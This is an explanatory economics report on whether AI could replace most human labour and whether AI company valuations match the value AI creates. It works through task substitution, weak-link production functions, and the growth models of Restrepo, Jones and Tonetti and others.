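# Could AI Replace Most Human Labour, and Do AI Company Valuations Match the Value Created?

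## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do mental work, such as writing, programming, reading contracts or answering customers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have brought these systems into many kinds of offices, and investors have put very large sums into the firms that build them. This has led to two debates. The first is whether AI could do most of the work people are now paid for, or will mainly make human work more valuable. The second is whether the prices investors put on AI companies match the economic value AI has produced or is likely to produce.

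Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it spreads through most industries and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Much of the disagreement about AI's effect on work is over whether AI is another general-purpose technology or something without precedent. The unprecedented case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this report means AI that can do all economically valuable work without human input.

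### Who expects mass replacement, and who doubts it

Some of the starkest predictions come from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His position has varied since then, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was describing workers who lose 90% of their job to automation, spend all their time on the other 10% and get roughly ten times as much done. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, and thought this might be "an intrinsic property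 of the technology".

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that AI had not yet had a significant impact on the US labour market and that he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. This does not quite contradict Amodei, since McCrory was describing the present and the next twelve months. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June with separate sets of measures for US unemployment of about 5%, for about 10%, and for something worse. In September it outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) takes its headline from the loss that could follow within four years.

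Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made a stronger prediction than Amodei and then partly retreated from it. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected work to be optional in 10 to 20 years, like growing vegetables at home instead of buying them. At the White House on 29 September 2026 he was more moderate. "Jobs have always changed," he said, recalling the buildings full of human "computers" who once worked out bank interest by hand. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, notes that Musk still expects machines to produce enough for a "universal high income", but now also expects demand for human labour to hold up during the transition.

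Politicians have picked up the theme. Senator Bernie Sanders's office published a report warning that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs over ten years, and Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, called mass unemployment caused by AI "a potential crisis on the horizon". Both examples come from Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that also breaks the alarmed position into its premises:

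1. Within about ten years, and perhaps sooner, AI will be good enough to do nearly everything that most white-collar jobs involve.
2. Employers will prefer these systems and lay off large numbers of people.
3. New jobs will not make up for the ones that disappear.

The case for the first premise is mostly extrapolation. Developers keep adding compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, and finding ways to get more out of it. The case for the second is based on cost. Software works around the clock and needs no health insurance, while top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour. The case for the third is based on breadth. Earlier machines affected particular trades over decades and still needed people to load and operate them, whereas AI is improving within years and across many fields, so displaced workers may find that similar jobs are disappearing too.

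All three premises have to hold. Someone who gives the first a 70% chance, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 70% if both are true should put the conclusion at about 34%. People who agree about how good AI will get can therefore still disagree about jobs.

The doubters question different premises. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the first two. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, partly because AI systems have improved much faster in capability than in reliability. Tawil points out that if a system is right 99% of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that neither theory nor data support the "exuberant forecasts" of quick productivity gains. David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, also economists, question the third premise. They think AI could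 create more work than it destroys if institutions push it that way. Autor calls this an argument about what is possible, not a forecast.

Both sides include economists and technologists, though. The economist Anton Korinek thinks labour could become "optional for the economy" if AGI arrives. The technology investor Marc Andreessen has written that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

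### One job, task by task

A task is a unit of work within a job, and most jobs consist of many tasks. A bookkeeper for small firms, for example, enters invoices and receipts, sorts expenses into categories, matches the ledger against the bank statement and runs the payroll. She also chases customers who have not paid, asks the owner about payments that make no sense, answers queries from the tax office and explains what the figures mean. Suppose each of these eight tasks takes an hour per client per month, and AI takes over the first four.

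Those four tasks show substitution, where a machine does a task in place of a person and so lowers demand for that person's work on it. The other four show complementarity, where a machine makes the remaining human work more valuable because output needs both. Clients want both a tidy ledger and a conversation about it. Now that the ledger takes no human time, a finished set of books needs four hours of her work instead of eight, so each hour she works produces twice as much.

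Whether the town needs more or fewer bookkeepers depends on the clients. Suppose there are 1,000 clients and each needs eight hours of bookkeeping a month. That makes 8,000 hours, or 50 bookkeepers working 160 hours each. Assume for now that the software is free, hourly pay stays the same and clients get the entire saving, so the price of bookkeeping halves.

| Clients after the price halves | Hours of human work a month | Bookkeepers |
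|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no response) | 4,000 | 25 |
| 1,600 | 6,400 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | 75 |

The number of bookkeeping jobs stays the same if clients buy twice as much bookkeeping, at which point they spend as much on it in total as before. If they buy less, bookkeepers lose jobs, even though half of their work still needs a person. By the same arithmetic, if workers keep only 10% of the job, as in Amodei's example, customers must buy ten times as much for the number of jobs to stay the same.

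In some markets, demand grows enough to preserve jobs when productivity rises, and in others it does not. Tawil's example of productivity rising while employment falls is a shop where one employee and four kiosks replace four cashiers, but shoppers do not buy four times the groceries. Employment among hand-weavers also fell after the mechanised loom was introduced. Autor, on the other hand, thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code looks "almost limitless". Bookkeeping is hard to classify. A firm needs only one set of accounts, so growth would have to come from traders who now do their own books, or from owners who decide they want a weekly cash forecast. In Anthropic's framework, the outcome is partly a choice for employers, who can use AI to get the same output from fewer people or more output from the same people. Employers do have that choice, but they can only choose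 more output if somebody buys it.

Researchers often report an occupation's exposure, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure job losses. The bookkeeper's exposure is 50% in every row of the table, including the one where employment rises by half.

The elasticity of substitution matters just as much as the clients' response to price, and the two are easy to confuse. It measures how easily one input replaces another in production. When it is high, an owner short of human advice can make do with more automated reports. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output however plentiful the others are. If no client can close the year until a person has dealt with the tax office, the hours available for tax queries limit how many clients the town can serve, and unlimited data entry does not help. Such a task, called a weak link or bottleneck,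 keeps people in demand as long as only people can do it. Economists' formal models of AI and work differ largely over how long these weak links will last.

In this example, labour productivity, which governments measure as output per hour worked, has doubled because an hour now supports twice as many clients. Part of that gain may come from more computers and software per worker. To estimate a technology's own contribution, economists usually look at total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains.

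### Benefit, profit and price

The example so far assumed that the software was free. Suppose the bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, so a client used to pay $240 a month, and the AI company charges each client $20 a month for a service that costs $15 to run. The client now pays $120 for four hours of human work and $20 for the software, $140 in all, and saves $100. The AI company makes $5 per client.

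Public arguments about AI companies tend to confuse three amounts. The first is the benefit AI creates, which here is $105 per client per month, the $120 of labour saved minus the $15 it cost to run the software. This assumes that the bookkeeper's freed hours go to other work worth as much, and the benefit is smaller if she is left unemployed. The second is the profit the AI company keeps, which is $5. Value capture is the part of a technology's benefit that its makers keep as profit, while the rest goes to customers, workers and rivals, and here it is under 5%. With the same software, the company could charge almost $120 and keep nearly all the benefit if it had no competitors, but many competitors would push the price down towards $15.

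How much the AI company charges also affects jobs. At $140, the price of bookkeeping has fallen by 42% instead of 50%. If clients as a group still spend what they did before, there will be about 1,714 of them instead of 2,000, and the town will employ 43 bookkeepers instead of 50. Labour share, the percentage of output paid to workers as wages and benefits, also falls in this tiny economy, from 100% to 86%.

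The third amount is a company's valuation, the price investors put on the whole company now for profit that may come later. It is the share price times the number of shares, or the price implied by a private funding round. A company's fundamental value is what its future profits are worth today, after discounting for time and risk. Discounting works like compound interest in reverse. At 10% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth $100 ÷ 1.10¹⁰, or about $39, now. Small changes in expected growth make a big difference to fundamental value. At the same 10%, a profit of $100 a year for ever is worth $1,000, and one that starts at $100 and grows by 5% a year is worth $2,000, although both are $100 in the first year.

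Profit also differs from cash flow. AI companies and their suppliers spend enormous sums on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, which is called capital expenditure. Accountants spread that cost over the years the assets are in use, but the companies pay at the start. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure, and it can be negative for years even when the company reports a profit.

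A bubble is a period in which prices are far above fundamental value. The definition is hard to apply because fundamental value depends on future profits. Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubts that the idea has any use unless someone can predict the end of a bubble in real time. Even a crash does not prove there was a bubble, because the earlier price may have been reasonable given what investors knew at the time.

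### Where the two questions meet

The questions about work and money are connected because some companies now present human labour as their market. In August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, exceeded $30 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, citing the Wall Street Journal, explains that the company started from all the work AI models could complete, whereas software companies normally start from what customers spend on software. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist at Backed VC, described the market for products like Claude as "essentially the labor market for that work output". US output is about $32.5 trillion a year and wages are only part of it, so a figure this large must include much of the wage bill of other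 countries.

SpaceX made a similar claim when it set out to sell shares to the public. Wang and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion from AI for businesses, while aiming for a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion. Even that estimate excludes Russia and China, according to Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026). Executives who predict that AI will do most human work are therefore also describing how much their companies could sell. Amodei says he gives his warnings so that governments have time to prepare, which may well be true, but he also has a financial interest in the forecast.

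Every step in the bookkeeping example lies between the wage bill and a share price. Suppose AI did take over $30 trillion worth of work a year, and competition held its price to a tenth of the wages it replaced. Revenue would be $3 trillion. If a fifth of that were profit, the world's AI companies would share $600 billion, or 2% of the $30 trillion. Brunicki himself told Nolan that cheaper, industry-specific models built on open-source systems could reduce Anthropic's share of the market. He expects serious investors to set the $30 trillion aside and look at nearer targets, such as Anthropic's reported ambition of close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. Those sales would be less than 1% of the $30 trillion.

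A person can consistently believe that AI will replace most workers and that AI shares cost too much, because competition could pass the gains to customers. Delay also reduces what the shares are worth. At a 10% discount rate, $100 of profit that arrives in twenty years instead of ten is worth about $15 today, not $39, so investors can be right about the technology and still lose most of their money. AI companies could also earn enough to justify very high share prices without mass unemployment, if AI replaces no more than a few tasks in each job but hundreds of millions of workers need it and only a handful of companies can supply it.

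AI companies also have separate valuations, so some could be right and others wrong. Brunicki expects this wave to produce companies larger than any before them, but also expects many of the start-ups now raising money at multi-billion-dollar valuations to "go to zero".

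## Economic models in which AI replaces workers

The bookkeeper kept half her tasks because AI could not do them. Some economists have tried to work out what would happen to pay if AI could do every task, and an older version of the argument uses horses as its example.

### Horses and tractors

In the newsletter article *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues against comparing workers to horses. He notes that the US horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, but that farms had only about 3 million horses and mules left by 1960.

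For most of the nineteenth century, new machines increased demand for horses. The railway cut the coach trade between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine coaches a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains left passengers and goods at stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, this local work more than made up for the lost coach work. The steam engine therefore replaced horses in transport between towns but raised demand for them in local transport. The internal combustion engine could do both kinds of transport and could also pull a plough.

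The "lump of labour fallacy" is the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) points out that someone in the early 1900s could have cited sixty years of growth in horse numbers to dismiss worries about horses being replaced as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", shortly before engines replaced most working horses. Past job growth is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a machine could do every task.

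Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared workers to horses replaced by tractors in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) and again in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) has reprinted. He did not think lower wages would save jobs for long. A farmer could delay buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats, but tractors kept improving, and horses and people both need a minimum to live on.

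Leontief also noticed that productivity statistics can mislead. Labour productivity is output divided by the workers still employed, so it can rise quickly while employers need workers less and less. Similarly, the harvest per working horse rose every year that tractors replaced horses. Calls per telephone operator also keep rising after an exchange installs automatic switchboards, and the figure grows without limit as the number of operators falls to zero.

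### Why people are not quite horses

Leontief pointed out that people, unlike horses, can vote. In the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprinted, he joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress might have kept 20 million of them at pasture and charged their upkeep to the military budget. He proposed shorter working hours combined with income from the state. He opposed raising hourly pay to make up for the shorter hours, because that would give employers another reason to automate.

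People can also own the machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the example of Alaska, where voters set up a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 each in 2014. But most people own very little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites Gini coefficients for the United States, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). They are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Without a policy like Alaska's, the income from machines would go mainly to people who are already rich, and even with one, neither votes nor dividends would keep anybody in work.

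The other replies are that people's wants are endless and that some of them can only be met by another person. Brynjolfsson and McAfee do not think endless wants are enough to protect jobs, since enormous growth in demand for transport did not keep horses in work. They put more weight on the wish for human company, which is part of what people pay for in a play, a good teacher or a favourite bar.

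Albrecht argues in Economic Forces that people can change work when spending moves. If AI makes accounting cheap, clients spend the money they save on something else, and human labour becomes worthless only if nobody is involved in making anything they buy. In his example, AI takes over 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care and live performance, where at least 30% of the price pays for human work. Workers then still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of all spending. He made up these inputs to show how low that minimum could be, so 4.5% is not a forecast.

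Albrecht also reports the best objection he knows, which is the economist Philip Trammell's argument that AI will keep inventing new products that compete with human ones. The original Coca-Cola similarly fell from half of the soda market to under a fifth as other drinks multiplied. Leontief objected instead that workers have been moving into services for decades, and that this movement has to slow down once services make up most of the economy.

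### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, uses a mathematical model instead of the horse analogy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI exists, meaning that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work that people do, and that the world's stock of compute grows without limit.

For each kind of work he writes

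X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work done, L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. AGI means that α is a finite number for every kind of work. It can still be a very large number. Restrepo accepts that a machine may need enormous amounts of compute to make up for a therapist's human touch, and that using it might then make no sense. For physical work he assumes that computers control machinery, and he counts the energy together with the compute.

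He then divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy cannot keep growing for ever unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed, at a bounded price, while everything else grows. His examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, and he suspects that the work of academic economists is also supplementary.

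In a simple example, a village of 100 workers produces bundles, each made of one unit of farming and one unit of nursing. Both tasks are bottlenecks because every bundle needs both. Without AI, 50 people farm and 50 nurse, the village makes 50 bundles, and each worker earns half a bundle. With AI, matching a farmer takes 1 unit of compute and matching a nurse takes 4, so a bundle made entirely by AI uses 5 units.

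If the village gave all the farming to AI and all the nursing to people, it could never produce more than 100 bundles, because it has only 100 nurses. As compute grows and nursing stays scarce, the price of nursing rises until it is worth using compute for nursing too. The same reasoning applies to any bottleneck, so AI eventually does at least part of each one. Supplementary work is different because its price never has to rise that far.

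Once AI can do both jobs, people are most useful where they save the most compute. That is nursing, where each worker saves 4 units. The 100 workers together are therefore worth 400 units of compute, and if Q is the village's compute, output is

(Q + 400) ÷ 5

The village's output used to depend on combining compute and people, but now it is the sum of what each produces. Restrepo proves that production takes this additive form in the long run whatever the original production function, plus a limited term for the supplementary work that people keep.

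| Compute | Bundles | Wage, in bundles | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 400 | 160 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 800 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 8,000 | 0.8 | 1% |

The wage is 0.8 because a nurse saves 4 units of compute, enough to make four-fifths of a bundle. No employer would pay more, since compute could do the job for that price, and competition between employers keeps the wage from settling lower. The wage stays above zero as long as compute has other uses, but it stops growing, and all further growth goes to the owners of compute. Labour's share of income tends to zero, even though nobody's pay has fallen below its level before AI.

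The paper's title comes from this last point. Before AI, output would have halved if half the villagers had stopped working. In the bottom row of the table, the same loss of workers would reduce output only from 8,000 bundles to 7,960.

The wage for supplementary work that people keep is always below the cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise a machine would be doing it. In Restrepo's account, people keep this work because so many of them are available to do it that their pay is too low to justify using compute instead.

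Restrepo also proves that total wages under AGI are at least as high as in an economy without any AI. Any group of workers could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, moving them cannot raise total output, so what they add where they are now must be worth at least as much. This result holds on average, so some people can still lose. It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the no-AI zone has to compete with data centres for land and energy, wages can fall. Restrepo replies that AGI would help produce more energy and usable land, and that wages and rents together would still rise, but workers who own no land could still be worse off.

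### Why comparative advantage does not rescue the labour share

A common reply to predictions of mass unemployment is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if one of two countries is better at making everything, both gain when each concentrates on what it is relatively best at and they trade. By this argument people will always have work, because compute is limited and is best used where AI's lead over people is greatest.

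Comparative advantage holds in the village. People are relatively better at nursing, so they all become nurses, and everyone has a job. But the principle doesn't stop machines from nursing too. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and its costs set the prices. Restrepo treats AI as the large country, so the cost of machine nursing sets the price of human nursing. That price stays at 0.8 of a bundle however much compute the village adds.

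Comparative advantage can guarantee that people have something useful to do, but it does not determine what share of total income they will earn or whether they can live on it.

### Wages on the way there

In Restrepo's model, how wages change on the way to full automation depends on whether compute or methods are scarce. If compute is scarce, the changes are smooth, because employers automate each task only when they have enough compute to spare, and total wages rise throughout. If methods are scarce, wages can change suddenly. Suppose the village has 400 units of compute and AI can farm but not nurse. All 100 people nurse, there is more than enough compute for the farming, and each nurse earns one bundle. Once AI can also nurse, output jumps from 100 bundles to 160 and the wage drops from 1 bundle to 0.8.

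In their 2024 paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model machines automating tasks in order of complexity. If enough harder tasks always remain, workers can move to them and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do, wages collapse when machines reach it. Wages can also start to fall earlier, if automation moves faster than investment in new capital and too many people compete for the remaining tasks. Automated research could raise wages along with the returns to everything else, while a shortage of an input whose supply cannot be increased would make wages fall further.

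Wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, while average pay ends up higher in Restrepo's, partly because the two use different starting points. Restrepo compares the end of the process with an economy that has no AI and no compute, which in the village means 0.8 against 0.5. Korinek and Suh follow wages along the way, where they can first rise well above that level and then drop. Today's workers already use computers, so Restrepo's comparison may not tell them whether they stand to lose.

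### How much compute would it take?

Restrepo's figures can be used to estimate when the labour share would have to fall. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the labour share cannot exceed the human share of the world's total computing power, counting each person as the computing power needed to replace them. In 2023 the world's computers could do about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates for one human brain run from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸.

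At the low estimate of the brain's computing power, 8 billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. The limit on the labour share falls to one half only when the world has that much compute, which is 80,000 times the 2023 figure. At the high estimate, it would take 8 million times the 2023 figure. Even at the low estimate, all the computers of 2023 could have replaced only 100,000 people, so the limit has no practical effect until compute grows by several orders of magnitude.

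An 80,000-fold increase is a little over 16 doublings. From 1980 to 2007, world compute grew about a thousandfold, doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace it would reach the threshold in the late 2060s. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train and run frontier AI models is doubling every six months. If the whole world's capacity grew that fast from 2023, it would reach the threshold in about 2031. That rate applies only to the fastest-growing part of the industry, so 2031 is the early end of the range.

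The larger uncertainty is about software, because the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much computing a job requires. The machines that replaced Musk's buildings full of human "computers" need far fewer than 10¹⁶ operations a second to calculate bank interest. If AI could do the average person's work with 1% of the low brain estimate, the threshold would fall to 800 times the 2023 figure. But much human work is physical, and counting chips leaves out the robots needed to do it.

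### Do the premises hold?

In *Discussion*, a published reply to the paper, Neil Thompson of MIT and two colleagues doubt that compute can match people at everything (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025). Their example is sport, where spectators care that the competitors are human. They do not think this would stop growth, because output could keep expanding without such tasks if AI took over enough of the others. The objection is a bigger problem for the paper's conclusion about labour's share of income. As Albrecht also argues, that share does not fall to zero if people spend a steady fraction of their growing incomes on work that has to be done by humans.

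The reply also questions the assumption of constant returns, under which doubling every kind of work doubles the value people get. Historically, people have shifted their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they became richer. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could also hold back growth even if labour did not, unless AI found substitutes for them.

Thompson and colleagues are much less sure than Restrepo that workers' pay would benefit. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI, if they became far richer than everyone else, might use their influence to stop paying workers what their work was worth. The wage results all assume that workers are paid that amount.

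Their last criticism is of the assumption that compute will keep growing. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips, which most AI runs on, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can compensate, and from 2014 to 2023 their gains were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. That pace may not last, since algorithms have theoretical limits too. Even when AI can do a task, it may be cheaper to have a person do it. A 2024 analysis of computer-vision tasks, led by Maja Svanberg with Thompson among the co-authors, found that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

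I would put more weight on the definition and the timing than on the other objections. 

### Where the money and the data come from

Restrepo takes AGI and the growth of compute as given. Two papers from 2026 examine how automation would be funded and what AI systems would learn from.

Investment needs savings, and much of the world's saving comes out of wages, so automation that cuts wages too quickly could run out of funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which this danger ends because the savings of people who own machines and AI are enough to maintain the existing systems and automate further tasks. Breakaway can happen long before AI does everything. It can even become more secure while automation is lowering total output, if enough income moves from workers to the owners of AI.

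In this model, adding AI capacity lowers total labour income if AI is a close substitute for people and raises it if the two are different enough. Even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%, labour income can hold up if the remaining workers become productive enough.

They also work out what automating tasks means for jobs. A job needs a person until AI can do all its core tasks. Suppose jobs have eight core tasks, like the bookkeeper's, and each task is automated independently of the others. When AI can do half of all tasks, 99.6% of these jobs still need a person. At 90% of tasks the figure is 57%, because 1 − 0.9⁸ is 0.57, and at 99% it is under 8%. Most of these jobs therefore become fully automatic only after AI can do 90% of tasks. However, these figures count jobs with at least one human task left, not the number of people employed. The bookkeeping town could lose half its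 bookkeepers without any of their jobs becoming fully automatic.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns from records of work. Every task produces data, whether people or machines do it, and AI gets better at the task as the data accumulates, with diminishing returns. Whether AI ends up doing every task depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. If four times the data makes AI twice as good, full automation follows whenever the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 2 or less.

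This result is surprising because a low elasticity of substitution between tasks is supposed to protect people whose task is a weak link. But strong demand for such a task also means that people do a lot of it, and their work becomes training data. Labour, in the paper's words, "trains its own replacement", and wages eventually stop growing. When tasks substitute for each other more easily, production can concentrate on tasks where AI already has plenty of data. AI may then never learn the others, and wages can keep rising, unless data from one task helps AI with related tasks and the chain of related tasks connects the whole economy.

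Full automation takes a very long time in this model when the amount of capital is fixed, because the last tasks are automated slowly. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy reinvest its income, growth explodes within a finite time, but wages still stagnate. In Restrepo's model, growth does not explode even when AI does the scientific research, because compute grows at a fixed rate. The data model also generously assumes that the list of tasks never changes, so nobody invents new work, that data never goes out of date, and that AI's ability at a task has no ceiling. AI companies hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training material, which suggests that ordinary work does not yet supply all the data they need.

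### Who would earn the income

In Restrepo's model, all income that does not go to workers goes to the owners of compute. Nobody earns anything from knowing how to build AGI, because he assumes perfect competition, under which a developer without its own chips would pay everything it earned to rent them. Growiec and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They expect software to be easy to copy and physical equipment to be slow to build, so once AI can do all essential work, the share of income going to compute and robots rises towards 100%. If AI remains a tool that people need to operate, income is eventually divided between human workers and physical capital, and AI software's share tends to zero.

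An investor who expects full automation therefore still has to decide whether to own the models or the data centres. Real AI companies have some market power. Growiec and colleagues expect a few developers to dominate because training a frontier model is expensive, and suspect that developers are keeping prices low for now to grow.

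## Economic models in which people remain necessary

In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income falls to zero because AI ends up doing at least part of every bottleneck task. Many growth economists accept that this could happen one day, but they expect it to take decades and human work to stay scarce in the meantime. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones treats tasks like this as the weak links of the economy.

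### What unlimited software would add

Software makes up about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy. Suppose AI made it free and unlimited. To see how much richer the country would be, split all work into software, S, and everything else, E, and write the elasticity of substitution between them as σ. When σ is 0.5, the weak-link production function for total output Y is

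1/Y = 0.02/S + 0.98/E

S, E and Y all start at 1. If software doubles, 1/Y falls to 0.01 + 0.98 = 0.99, and output rises by 1%. Ten times as much software raises output by 1.8%. With unlimited software, the first term disappears and 1/Y is 0.98, so output rises by 2%. It cannot rise further because the other 98% of the work has not changed.

For other values of σ the function is

Y = (a·S^((σ−1)/σ) + b·E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

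where a and b are weights. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the software term still vanishes when S becomes unlimited. If the unlimited task used to account for a share s of output, output grows by a factor of

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s), so an unlimited supply of half of all tasks doubles output.

| Share of output that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
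|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears, and a single unlimited task makes output infinite. The figure of 1.19 for half of all tasks matches the 19% rise in GDP that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites from Jones's work if AI replaced all cognitive labour.

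The evidence for a low σ comes partly from computers. In the late 1990s the share of US business income that went to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. Since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computers were a good substitute for other inputs, businesses would have shifted their spending towards computers as they got cheaper. Statistical estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the estimates for capital and labour also reflect firms' freedom to automate.

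A low σ is good for workers and bad for sellers of the abundant input. As software becomes abundant, its price falls faster than its quantity grows, so its makers receive a shrinking share of total spending.

The formula also holds everything else fixed, which matters more for cognitive work than for software. If AI took over office work and office workers became carers or electricians, E would rise and output would grow by more than the table shows.

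### Measuring past automation with a chatbot

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. The latest full version, dated 29 March, carries a warning that the numbers may change.

To find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes a report. They had it list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimate how far each task was automated in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

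The other main ingredient is the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

One result is that automating a task does not in itself raise productivity, because a firm replaces a person with a machine at the point where the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. In private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

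Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Without new automation, it would have grown by only about 0.2% a year, a reduction of 87%. Machines would have become much better at a fixed set of tasks, but the remaining tasks would have held output back.

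That percentage depends on σ, which they set at 0.3. With σ = 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with σ = 0.5 it rises to 134%, which means that productivity would have fallen without automation. The results depend even more on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the lead of machines over people drops from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The instructions for the car industry ask ChatGPT to consider the fraction of farms that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the version for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, says automation contributed around half of past growth.

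### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research improves machines, which makes more automation worthwhile. They run the model in two ways.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy could have infinite incomes, so the date only marks where the model breaks down. Even this extreme case takes decades to reach that point.

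The numbers have changed with each version, though the broad picture has stayed the same. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (January 2026) put output 19% higher by 2060 in the slow case. In Jones's slides of 1 May, the 13% has become 15%, and growth in 2040 in the fast case is 13% a year instead of just under 10%.

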